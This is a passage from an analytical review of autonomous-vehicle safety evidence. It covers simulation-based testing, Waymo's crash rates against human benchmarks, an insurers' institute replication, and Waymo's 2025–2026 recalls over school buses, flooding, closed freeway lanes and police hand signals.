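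### Training on the failures found

Developers can also train a policy on its own failures, as the World Engine team did with rebuilt scenes. *RefineDrive* (2026) runs a policy on its training scenes and keeps those where the policy's plan causes an at-fault collision or leaves the drivable area. It then trains the policy on corrected plans, and after that with reinforcement learning. *SPHINX* (2026) explains that starting from a policy's own mistakes helps because a varied set of invented scenarios may contain little that this particular policy needs to learn.

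Correcting one failure can bring back another, so *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) aims to improve a policy over repeated rounds without losing earlier corrections. Guan and Li found that ordinary reinforcement learning on failures tripled the number of unsafe scenarios. They suggest that training on a whole drive that ends in a crash can change behaviour that needed no correction, because the drive also contains moments the policy handled well and moments when the crash was already unavoidable.

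Retraining a policy on the crashes found by a search also makes those crashes less useful for testing its safety. The policy should do well on them whether or not it has become safer elsewhere. A fair test needs a new search and a new estimate of the crash rate.

### The model of normal traffic

Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that on average they match plain simulation with the same traffic model. If that model is wrong, the estimates are wrong too. For example, if real drivers cut in sharply twice as often as simulated ones, the estimated rate of crashes from cut-ins will be half what it should be, and running more simulations will only make the wrong figure more precise. Small errors can also multiply, because the weight of a run is the product of the weights of successive actions. If the model overstates the probability of each of ten actions by 10 per cent,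 the run's weight is 2.6 times too large.

Researchers mainly respond by fitting the model to recorded traffic and crashes. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), each simulated driver has a small chance of overlooking a nearby vehicle for a while. The researchers adjust the chances of such errors until the mix of simulated crashes resembles the real one. The simulated drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. This is a useful check on the total crash rate, but a model adjusted to match crash records should resemble them. The records also mostly describe people reacting to other human drivers, who may behave differently from a driverless car.

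Simulated crashes may be unrealistic even when a simulation produces the right number of them. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) points out that simulations often leave out the emergency response, such as braking or swerving, between noticing a danger and hitting something. It uses records of real crashes in similar surroundings to guide the simulated drivers. *Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) also starts from crash data. The standard prediction model it used for comparison kept only the six most likely patterns of movement, so it under-represented rare and dangerous ones.

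### Coverage of scenarios

Importance sampling is unbiased only if q(x) is above zero for every run that could end in a crash. If the search never generates some type of crash, the estimate omits it. Feng and colleagues found a version of this problem during training, when a network that learned only from traffic it was currently generating could stop producing crashes that were awkward to measure. The estimated crash rate was then too low. They fixed this by collecting the training data with a separate, unchanging rule that made a dangerous manoeuvre 1 per cent of the time.

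In a separate set of prepared scenarios, Autoware hit a pedestrian who crossed the road outside a marked crossing in 79 per cent of cases. The laps used to estimate its crash rate appear to have included only other vehicles, since Liu and colleagues describe no pedestrians and report only collisions between vehicles. If so, the figure of one crash every 330 miles leaves out one of the software's worst known faults.

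*Coverage* is how fully a set of tests includes the situations that matter. In *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems*, Qian, Xu and colleagues (2026) choose cases from a very large study of everyday driving so that the selection resembles normal traffic and includes high-risk situations. This prevents a tester from picking only convenient cases, but the selection cannot include anything the study did not record.

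*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) measures how much of the true range of failures a search has reproduced. This requires knowing the true range in advance. The paper estimates it by plain simulation, which is practical only when failures are common enough to find that way.

The number of crashes a search finds is a poor measure of its coverage. Li, Sifakis and colleagues describe a search that produced 52 crashes, of which only four were distinct. The other 48 repeated those four with irrelevant objects added.

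The prepared scenarios in the Autoware study cover driving situations more formally. They test 14 driving skills, each at several levels of difficulty, and Autoware passed six. Liu and colleagues assume that a car which passes one case will very probably pass similar ones, and use this to calculate how many cases are needed to certify a skill. Tests of eight open-source driving systems by Li, Sifakis and colleagues give reason to doubt such assumptions. Most of the systems could pass a hard case and fail an easier one, or behave differently when restarted partway through a manoeuvre they had completed. A certificate for such a system may cover little more than the cases it was tested on.

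Another safeguard is to run several different searches. If one search finds 20 types of failure, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, a standard estimate of the total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. The searches have found 25 between them, so about five remain. This calculation assumes that the searches are independent and that every type is equally easy to find. Two searches in the same simulator both miss the failures it can't reproduce, which makes their lists overlap more and the estimated remainder too small. Feng and colleagues varied the road layout and the movements of other vehicles but not the weather, so repeating their search with a different algorithm would still find no crashes caused by fog.

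## Crash statistics from driverless fleets

Driverless fleets on public roads meet real drivers, so their crash records don't depend on a model of how other people drive, as simulated crash rates do. To interpret these records, researchers need a very large number of miles and a human crash rate from similar driving to compare with. Among US operators, only Waymo publishes enough mileage for this.

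### Waymo's record to June 2026

Waymo's Safety Impact page covers 271.3 million miles that its cars drove without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from Waymo's published rates and differences. The intervals treat the human rate as exact, which makes little difference because that rate comes from billions of miles.

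| Outcome of crash | Waymo | Expected for human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag fired in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

Waymo's injury-crash rate was 0.67 per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers. The figures for single cities are much less certain. Waymo reports 100 per cent fewer serious crashes in Atlanta, meaning it had none. But human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would have none by chance about one time in seven.

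The reduction also varies by type of crash. The table gives the main types that caused an injury.

| Type of injury crash | Waymo | Expected for human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 15 | 404 | 96% |
| Rear-end | 88 | 169 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 2 | 72 | 97% |
| With a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | 82% |

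Rear-end crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. Waymo's cars were in 88 of them, compared with 169 expected for human drivers. The human figure counts both cars in each crash, so the driver would have been in the front car in about 85 of the 169 cases. If Waymo's cars were in front in nearly all of their 88, they almost never hit the vehicle ahead, but other drivers hit them from behind about as often as they hit human-driven cars.

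### How Waymo builds the human comparison

Waymo starts with state records of police-reported crashes and annual mileage in the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. Crash rates are generally higher in a county's dense districts, so Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most.

The comparison counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. In 2022, drivers in the United States covered 3.2 trillion miles and had 5.9 million police-reported crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles. The rates per million miles were 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles. A fleet's rate counts each of its cars that crashes, so the matching human figure is 3.3. Using 1.9 would make the fleet look almost twice as dangerous as it is compared with human drivers.

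Waymo's comparison with human drivers doesn't adjust for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, so if robotaxis do more of their driving at night than other cars do, the comparison makes Waymo look worse than it should.

Drivers also fail to report many crashes to the police. Waymo uses a federal estimate that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported, so it counts each reported one as 1.47 crashes (1/0.68). Without this correction, the expected number of injury crashes would fall from 1,024 to about 696, and the reduction from 82 to 74 per cent. When Waymo announced the results in September 2026, it said that "at least 841 people" had avoided injury. That number is the difference between 1,024 and 183, so it is an estimate, not a minimum. Without the correction, it would be about 513. Waymo does not apply the correction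 to its figures for airbags and serious injuries.

Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, including those in which another car hits a stationary robotaxi. It excludes crashes in which nothing touched its vehicle or its vehicle was parked in a valid space, because police data do not count such vehicles either. The comparison would therefore miss a crash in which a robotaxi caused two other cars to collide but was not hit itself.

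Earlier versions of the analysis went through peer review. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024) found 80 per cent fewer injury crashes and 55 per cent fewer police-reported crashes than the human benchmarks over 7.1 million miles. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash, and found the largest reduction at junctions. Waymo publishes the mileage and the identifier of each crash report, so outsiders can recalculate the results.

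### An insurers' institute repeats the comparison

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, made its own comparison for 2021 to 2024. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the federal report on each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. This removed most of the minor incidents that companies must report and ordinary drivers would not. Of 736 crashes across all operators, 159 definitely or possibly met this standard. In 64 of those 159, a Waymo car was operating without a human driver.

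Those 64 crashes occurred over 49.957 million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 901,525 police-reported crash involvements over 221,992 million miles, excluding freeways. The rate ratio is therefore

(64 / 49.957) / (901,525 / 221,992) = 1.28 / 4.06 = 0.32,

which is a reduction of 68 per cent. Almost all the random error comes from the smaller count. The 95 per cent interval is

0.32 × exp(±1.96 × √(1/64 + 1/901,525)), or 0.25 to 0.40.

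For crashes with an injury, the ratio was 0.19, with an interval of 0.11 to 0.32. This agrees closely with Waymo's own result.

Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91 per cent less often than human drivers did. Other drivers ran into Waymo's cars 40 per cent less often than into cars driven by humans, but the confidence interval includes no difference. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19 per cent higher than the human rate, based on only three crashes. In Austin, Waymo's overall crash rate was 3 per cent higher, but this is based on two crashes in about half a million miles and is compatible with anything from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times that rate.

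The two analyses use very different crash rates for human drivers in San Francisco. The table shows injury crashes per million miles, with the IIHS rates multiplied by the same factor of 1.47.

| City | Waymo's cars | Human rate used by Waymo | Human rate from IIHS, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 1.96 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 2.54 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 2.09 |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 1.87 |

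Teoh and colleagues used the whole San Francisco urban area, including Oakland and other surrounding places. Waymo gives more weight to the parts where its cars drive, which is a better match in principle. But more than half of the injury crashes that Waymo expects from human drivers are in San Francisco, so the overall result depends heavily on this adjustment. With the corrected IIHS rates, the reduction in injury crashes across these four cities would be about 68 per cent instead of 82. Removing the correction for unreported crashes as well would leave about 53 per cent, though this last figure is unfair to Waymo because its own count includes injuries that drivers might never report.

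The IIHS study answers much of the objection that Waymo is assessing its own safety, though it is not fully independent of Waymo's analysis. Teoh and colleagues used Waymo's mileage data, and two of them had earlier written a checklist for such studies with Waymo's researchers. Their judgements about which crashes people would report were also subjective, although at least two of the three authors had to agree on each one or settle it by discussion.

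### Drunk drivers, old cars and empty robotaxis

The human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo argues that the average shows how its cars change the present level of safety, and that nobody records how many miles sober drivers cover. Both points are fair, but they leave open whether the cars are safer than a good driver. Good drivers would match the cars' rate of injury crashes only if such lapses accounted for about four in five human injury crashes. That is implausible for drunk driving alone, but less implausible for all lapses combined.

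Insurance data offer a partial test of the effect of older cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of liability claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, which the reinsurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo. Compared with all drivers, Waymo had 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for bodily injury. Compared with drivers of recent models only, it had 86 and 90 per cent fewer. The age of the cars therefore explains little of the difference. Unlike the crash counts, claims also depend on who was liable.

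An empty robotaxi has no occupants to injure, which lowers the injury rate of driverless fleets. Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) measured the effect across all operators' driverless crashes above a severity threshold from 2021 to 2024. Someone was hurt in 28 per cent of them, against 66 per cent of comparable human crashes. The figure was 44 per cent when the driverless car had a passenger, so empty cars account for about 42 per cent of the gap with human crashes. Waymo points out that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which an airbag fired fell by 82 per cent, the same as injury crashes. This is good evidence that empty cars do not explain most of Waymo's result.

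Remote staff can also give a Waymo car information in confusing situations. Waymo says this has always been part of the system's design. The crash rate reflects any benefit from this help, so it does not show how safely the car would drive without it.

The choice of operational design domain (ODD) also limits the result. Analysts object that the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Comparing the cars with human drivers in the same areas is fairer, but the result still applies only to those areas. None of the five cities gets much snow, and Waymo does not yet have enough freeway miles for a comparison.

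### Deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it considers its mileage too small. By IIHS counts, human drivers in the four urban areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would be involved in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles.

Waymo's count of crashes with a serious injury or worse implies that at most three were fatal, unless it is still waiting for police reports on others. A fleet with the same rate of fatal crashes as human drivers would have three or fewer about 15 per cent of the time, so the data do not yet show a lower death rate. At least one person has died. The Arizona Daily Star's *Data* describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist hit a Waymo car from behind, fell into the road and was struck by another car, whose driver fled. Waymo has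 now driven almost 275 million miles, the distance in RAND's calculation, but that figure applies to a fleet with no deaths.

Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This supports the idea that the cars prevent deaths, but the result depends on the simulator as well as the software.

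### Other operators

US companies don't have to publish the miles they drive, so most other fleets have crash counts but no crash rates. In the IIHS data for 2021 to 2024, 50 of the crashes that people might have reported to the police involved Cruise, which stopped driverless operation in October 2023, and 10 involved Zoox. These counts cannot show which company was safer, because a larger fleet would have more crashes at the same rate.

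*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) uses some mileage data that California collected from Cruise to compare its early driverless operation in San Francisco with Waymo's. Cruise had a higher crash rate over about three quarters of a million miles than Waymo had over about a million. The low crash rate in Waymo's later record therefore can't be assumed to apply to every driverless car.

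Tesla's driverless service had driven too few miles to judge its safety by July 2026, when Electrek put its total at 380,000 unsupervised miles. Human drivers at the IIHS rate would have about 1.5 police-reported crashes over that distance. Even zero crashes would be compatible with a true rate of up to 7.9 per million miles, nearly twice the human rate.

Jang compared types of crash, which doesn't require mileage data. He used a language model to help sort the federal reports into the categories used for police data. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which a car turned across another's path were both a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. In the more severe rear-end crashes, the driverless car was struck about eight times as often as it struck the other vehicle, whereas the two are equally common for human drivers. The pattern was similar when Waymo's crashes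 were excluded, though the numbers were then very small. These shares don't measure the overall level of risk, because a fleet with ten times as many crashes of every type would have the same shares.

### Supervised miles

Companies that sell driver assistance have recorded far more miles than any robotaxi fleet, but with a human driver supervising the software. The driver corrects some of its errors, but supervision also creates risks that a driverless car doesn't have. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that monitoring is monotonous and wears down people's attention, and that many drivers trust these systems too much.

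A supervised system's crash rate can therefore be higher or lower than the software's own, and we can't tell which from the rate alone. Drivers also choose when to switch the system on, so its miles may come from easier roads. The same problem affects test cars with professional safety drivers. Chen and Shladover found that these cars had a crash rate similar to that of human drivers, but this is weak evidence of how the cars would have driven alone.

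### Federal crash reports

US crash data come mainly from the Standing General Order, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued in 2021. The order covers both driverless cars and Level 2 driver assistance, and requires companies to report crashes on public roads if the system was active at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash. At first, companies running driverless cars had to report almost any contact. An amendment effective 16 June 2025 set property-damage thresholds closer to those for police reports. A fall in reports after that date may therefore mean only that companies no longer have to report the smallest crashes.

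NHTSA designed the order to find defects, so the reports are awkward to use for calculating crash rates. Several companies may report the same crash, and each may send updates, so Teoh and colleagues had to reduce 1,692 records to 977 incidents. The reports do not distinguish staff who steer a car remotely from those who only send it guidance. The reports also use different injury categories from the police.

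Some entries in crash data, such as whether a car was towed, mean different things for robotaxis and ordinary cars. Jang counted 791 crashes after which only the automated car was towed and 159 after which the other party's vehicle was. Damage cannot explain this difference, because robotaxis are usually struck by the other vehicle, often while stationary. Operators tow a car that can no longer drive itself even if the damage is slight. Treating every tow as a sign of a severe crash would therefore exaggerate the severity of robotaxi crashes.

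The companies also write the descriptions and can black out parts of them. In 18 per cent of the crashes where an airbag fired, the description did not mention the airbag and contained nothing else that led Jang's language model to class the crash as one that people would report. Researchers who rely on the descriptions alone will miss some serious crashes. Teoh and colleagues consider reading every description by hand unsustainable as fleets grow, and they want NHTSA to require monthly mileage by location.

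### Past software and the next version

Waymo's total of 271 million miles combines many software releases. Waymo says that separating the miles by release would make the results less precise, and that recent miles already count for more because the fleet has grown. The second point is correct, since Waymo's cars drove about 51 million of those miles between April and June 2026.

The first point is now weaker, at least for injuries. Human drivers would have had about 200 injury crashes over those three months of driving. Waymo (2026) also reported an 82 per cent reduction for the period up to March, which implies that its cars had between 31 and 39 injury crashes in the following three months. The most recent quarter was therefore about as safe as the long-run average. Quarterly results would be precise enough to publish and would show changes that are hard to see in a running total.

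A single update is harder to judge. If an update doubled the rate of injury crashes, Waymo would need to drive about 13 million miles with it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. The whole fleet takes over three weeks to drive that far, and by then the update would have caused about nine additional injury crashes. Detecting a doubling of serious-injury crashes would take around 800 million miles, or four years at the fleet's pace in the spring of 2026.

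Waymo's record shows that a system containing a policy trained partly by reinforcement learning can have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on city streets. It doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the policy and how much to the sensors, maps, runtime checks and remote staff. The low crash rate has carried over to at least one new city, Atlanta, where Waymo's cars had seven injury crashes and human drivers would have had about 56. However, Atlanta's surface streets resemble those where the cars already drove, and in 2026 the same fleet had trouble with closed lanes on freeways. Retraining can change a policy's behaviour in any situation, so evidence that the next version is safe has to come mostly from tests before its release.

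## Recalls and investigations

Crash rates leave out failures that don't end in a crash, such as a robotaxi driving at speed through a closed freeway lane. The public learns of such failures mainly from recalls and official investigations. Like a case report in medicine, each recall or investigation describes what went wrong but not how often it happens.

US law requires a manufacturer to notify NHTSA when it finds a safety defect. NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* explains that the requirement applies even if the company has already fixed every vehicle. Waymo owns its fleet, so its recalls consist of software updates or limits on where the cars drive, and the cars usually stay in service.

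Waymo's early recalls followed collisions. KTVU's *Waymo recalls more than 1,200 self-driving cars after minor crashes* reports that the company recalled 444 vehicles in February 2024 after two minor crashes in Arizona, and more than 670 later that year after a car hit a utility pole. It recalled another 1,212 in May 2025 after 16 collisions with gates, chains and similar obstacles. Only one of the five recalls since December 2025 followed a collision. They cover largely the same cars, so the vehicle counts overlap.

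| Recall | Vehicles | Fault | Collisions | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Moved off past stopped school buses | None | Software update |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed but did not stop for flooded lanes | None, but a flood carried off one empty car | Restricted operation at first |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway work zones | None | Software update and operational changes |
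| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | None | No freeway driving for now |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Moved off after losing sight of a police officer | One | Software update |

### Closed freeway lanes in 2026

On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past a ramp-closure sign into a freeway work zone. Five more cars did the same on 19 April. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed on 17 June, a company committee began reviewing these events on 20 April. The committee restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved how the cars recognized and responded to closures.

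On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day. A passenger on one such trip in May told CBS News that the car sped up despite construction signs and lights, with police in the distance (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). On 8 June, Waymo decided to recall all 3,871 cars that could drive on freeways without a human driver.

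An amended version of NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), dated 2 July, describes the remedy. New software recognised work zones better, gave them more priority over other freeway hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a work zone. The company began updating cars on 16 June, resumed freeway driving on 25 June and finished the updates by 29 June.

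The problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, Waymo changed the cars' approved scope of operation to reduce their exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three more cars entered lanes closed off with cones, according to Boursorama's *Waymo explique que ce rappel fait suite à 11 nouveaux incidents*. Waymo then tightened the restrictions, and by 11 November all 4,488 cars had an interim remedy, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*.

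California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". It cited three cars that had entered a work zone on Route 101 near Burlingame and another that had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic on Interstate 280. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) gives the DMV's dates for the two incidents as 5 and 6 November. Waymo's filing puts three entries into closed lanes on 9 November, so either two groups of three cars did this within a week or one of the dates is wrong. The difference matters because only entries after 6 November show that the new limits failed, as the three in Waymo's filing would.

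The DMV says the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action for the May incidents. Before the cars can return, Waymo has to show that they can detect and respond to work zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. Waymo also stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets, and continues to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. It filed the new recall on 19 November and had no final remedy by 30 November.

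Waymo replied that the Route 101 encounters involved no injuries or collisions. It also called the freeway episodes "largely isolated incidents" (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The episodes may have been rare, but their cause was not isolated, because the same kind of error led to two recalls within six months. The lack of collisions is also limited reassurance. The two recalls describe 24 entries, and even if these were independent, 24 entries without a collision would be compatible with a collision risk of up to 12 per cent per entry.

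### The trade-off behind the June recall

In its June filing, Waymo attributes the May work-zone entries to the system "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", failing to recognise the work zone, or both. The quoted phrase is from the description of the defect. Waymo left the form's separate field for the cause blank.

A simple model shows how either error could send a car into a closed lane. Suppose the software compares the expected harm of two choices and moves into the coned lane if

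p_c · w_c < p_h · w_h.

Here p_c is the estimated probability that the lane is closed, and w_c is the weight on entering a closed lane. p_h is the probability of hitting some other hazard by staying put, and w_h is the weight on hitting it. If p_h is 0.02 and w_h is 100, staying put has an expected harm of 2. If w_c is 20 and the car estimates only a 5 per cent chance that the lane is closed, moving over has an expected harm of 1, so the car enters. It would stay out if it recognised the closure. But if w_c is only 1, the car enters even when it is certain the lane is closed.

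Correcting the first error requires better recognition, and correcting the second requires a higher weight. Waymo's June remedy changed both. If the weight were too high, however, a stray cone could stop the car from steering around a real obstacle. With w_c at 1,000, a 0.3 per cent chance of a closure would outweigh the other hazard.

This resembles the faulty rewards described earlier, in which progress could outweigh a crash. But no filing attributes the closed-lane fault to reinforcement learning. The wrong priority could have come from a reward, recorded human driving or an engineer's rule, and Waymo has not published enough about its training to show which.

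Waymo's validation layer did not stop these cars. It may not have treated a closed lane as forbidden, or it may have relied on the same mistaken view of the road as the Driver.

### School buses

The school-bus recall also involved a conflict between priorities. All 50 US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. Waymo had also designed its cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles, which include school buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the problem began when a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. Some cars that had stopped for a bus then classified themselves as blocking it or another priority vehicle, and drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

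In the model above, p_h rose while the weights stayed the same, so an engineer who checked only the priorities would have found nothing new. Regression testing is meant to catch this kind of side effect, but Waymo identified it from driving on the road. The first known event was on 22 September. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, and an update reached every affected car between 5 and 17 November.

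Waymo linked 12 citations to this fault and reported no collisions. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 illegal passes, including one in which a student was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school. In KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025), Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, said he believed the update had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses. Waymo's safety board had considered how often people pass buses illegally, but the filing doesn't give that rate or the rate for Waymo's cars.

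Austin issued a 20th citation after Waymo said it had fixed the software, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*. The NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, is examining further cases from 12 and 14 January 2026. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an investigation into whether a remedy worked, covering 2,895 cars. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations occurred after the remedy was supposed to be complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

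### Flood water and hand signals

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected that the water might be impassable, slowed down and drove on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* reports that the flood, in San Antonio, swept the car away. The car detected the danger but responded wrongly, unlike the model in the earlier hypothetical case, which mistakes a flood for a wet road.

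Waymo used weather controls and map changes that day to restrict driving at times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. It filed a recall on 6 May with this restriction as the interim remedy. About two weeks later, according to SFist (2026), it suspended service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were still entering flooded streets.

The recall over manual traffic control followed a crash on 8 May at a junction where police were directing traffic. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), the car obeyed an officer's signal to stop, but crossing traffic then blocked its view of the officer. When the junction looked clear, the car drove forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

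The system had recognised the signal but did not retain it while the officer was out of view, so better hand-signal recognition alone would not fix the fault. In a Markov decision process, the state has to contain everything relevant to the next action, including an instruction the car can no longer see. Waymo says this was the only collision it linked to the fault. It began updating the cars in mid-September and finished on 6 November, six months after the crash.

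### Santa Monica and Cruise

Some investigations concern a single crash where it is unclear whether the system was at fault. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica during morning drop-off. According to NHTSA (2026), the child ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV and had minor injuries. Other children and a crossing guard were nearby.

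Waymo said that the car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact, and compared this with the likely response of an attentive human driver. At 6 mph, a car has about an eighth of the kinetic energy it has at 17 mph, so the braking probably spared the child a worse injury. But a comparison that starts when the child appears doesn't account for the speed the car chose beforehand. A careful driver might have passed double-parked cars outside a school more slowly. NHTSA and the NTSB are investigating the crash.

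A crash in San Francisco in October 2023 shows why investigators also need to know what a car does after the first impact. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. She was seriously injured, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls more than 1,200 automated vehicles after minor crashes* (2025). Pulling over is sensible after many minor collisions, but it was dangerous here because the pedestrian was under the car.

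Cruise's first reports to federal regulators in October 2023 left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian after hitting her. Later that month, California suspended the company's driverless permits and accused it of misrepresenting safety information. A crash count would record one collision whether or not the car had dragged her, so investigators needed the full video and an honest account from the company to learn what had happened.

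### Shared software and the problem of verifying a fix

Cars that run the same software are more likely than human drivers to repeat one another's mistakes, such as misreading a row of cones. The 13 entries in April and May happened on only three days, with one, five and seven cars. Waymo's filing does not identify the individual closures, but several cars could have misread the same one before anyone intervened. Shared software also lets Waymo update thousands of cars within days, though a faulty update spreads just as widely.

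After the June recall, the safety researcher Phil Koopman argued in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that Waymo had already tried quick fixes for school buses, floods and work zones, and that further incidents had followed each time. He asked why anyone should believe the next fix would work, and whether a move to end-to-end machine learning had made faults harder to correct. He also criticised Waymo for issuing recalls only after prominent news stories, even though earlier events had occurred over weeks or months. The flood filing does not fit that criticism well, since it lists one event and a decision to recall four days later. The closed-lane entries in November further support his main argument about quick fixes.

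A fix can fail because it is too narrow. The June software improved a car's response to emergency vehicles when the car detected that it might be in a work zone. A police traffic break on an open freeway is not a work zone, so that improvement would not have covered the incident on Interstate 280. A company can check a fix by replaying known failures in simulation, but the software may pass those tests and still fail at a closure with a different layout.

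Road driving provides better evidence, but it takes time. The fleet had eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, or one every 4.6 days. At that rate, it would have had about an even chance of going three days without an incident even if the limits of 6 November had changed nothing. By the 3/n bound, Waymo would need about 14 days without an incident to show any improvement. If the eight incidents came from only four closures, it would need about 28 days, because incidents at the same closure are not independent evidence.

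The school-bus citations allow a similar calculation. Waymo linked 12 citations over 51 days to the fault, or about one every four days. Thirteen days in term time without a citation would show that the rate had fallen, but it would take about 128 days to show that it had fallen by at least nine tenths. Waymo has gone about that long without a citation since March, even leaving out the summer holidays, which is fairly good evidence that citations have become much rarer. But a car can pass a bus illegally without receiving a citation, and the violations after November suggest that any success came from later changes rather than the original remedy.

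### Restricting where the cars drive

Waymo's fastest remedy is often to narrow the operational design domain, the conditions in which its cars are allowed to drive. It restricted driving near possible floods on the same day that floodwater carried away one of its cars, whereas a software fix for handling manual traffic control took months. Such restrictions can keep a car out of the conditions that expose a fault, but they don't correct the fault.

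This works better when the company can easily identify those conditions. A car that stays off freeways cannot enter a closed freeway lane, and Waymo can enforce that limit with a map. Avoiding only the freeways with closed lanes requires knowing about each closure before a car arrives. Waymo can load planned roadworks in advance, but it may not know about a lane that police closed a few minutes ago. The limits of 6 November reduced exposure to closed lanes but failed within three days, and Waymo then removed the cars from freeways altogether. Flooding is similarly hard to predict street by street.

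### Failures without a denominator

These cases show that particular failures happened, but not how common they are. Eleven closed-lane incidents would be about 1 per cent of encounters if the cars had met 1,000 closed lanes, and about 0.01 per cent if they had met 100,000. Waymo has not published how many closed lanes its cars met or how many freeway miles they drove in the period. It expanded its California service area in August, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026), so the autumn incidents could be due to more driving rather than worse software.

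Crash counts have the same limitation. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars were in 536 of the 572 crashes involving autonomous vehicles in California in 2026 by 19 November, but gives no mileage. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) notes that Waymo's crashes per million miles were falling when the ban became public. Waymo's cars can be in most of these crashes while their crash rate falls, particularly since Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways.

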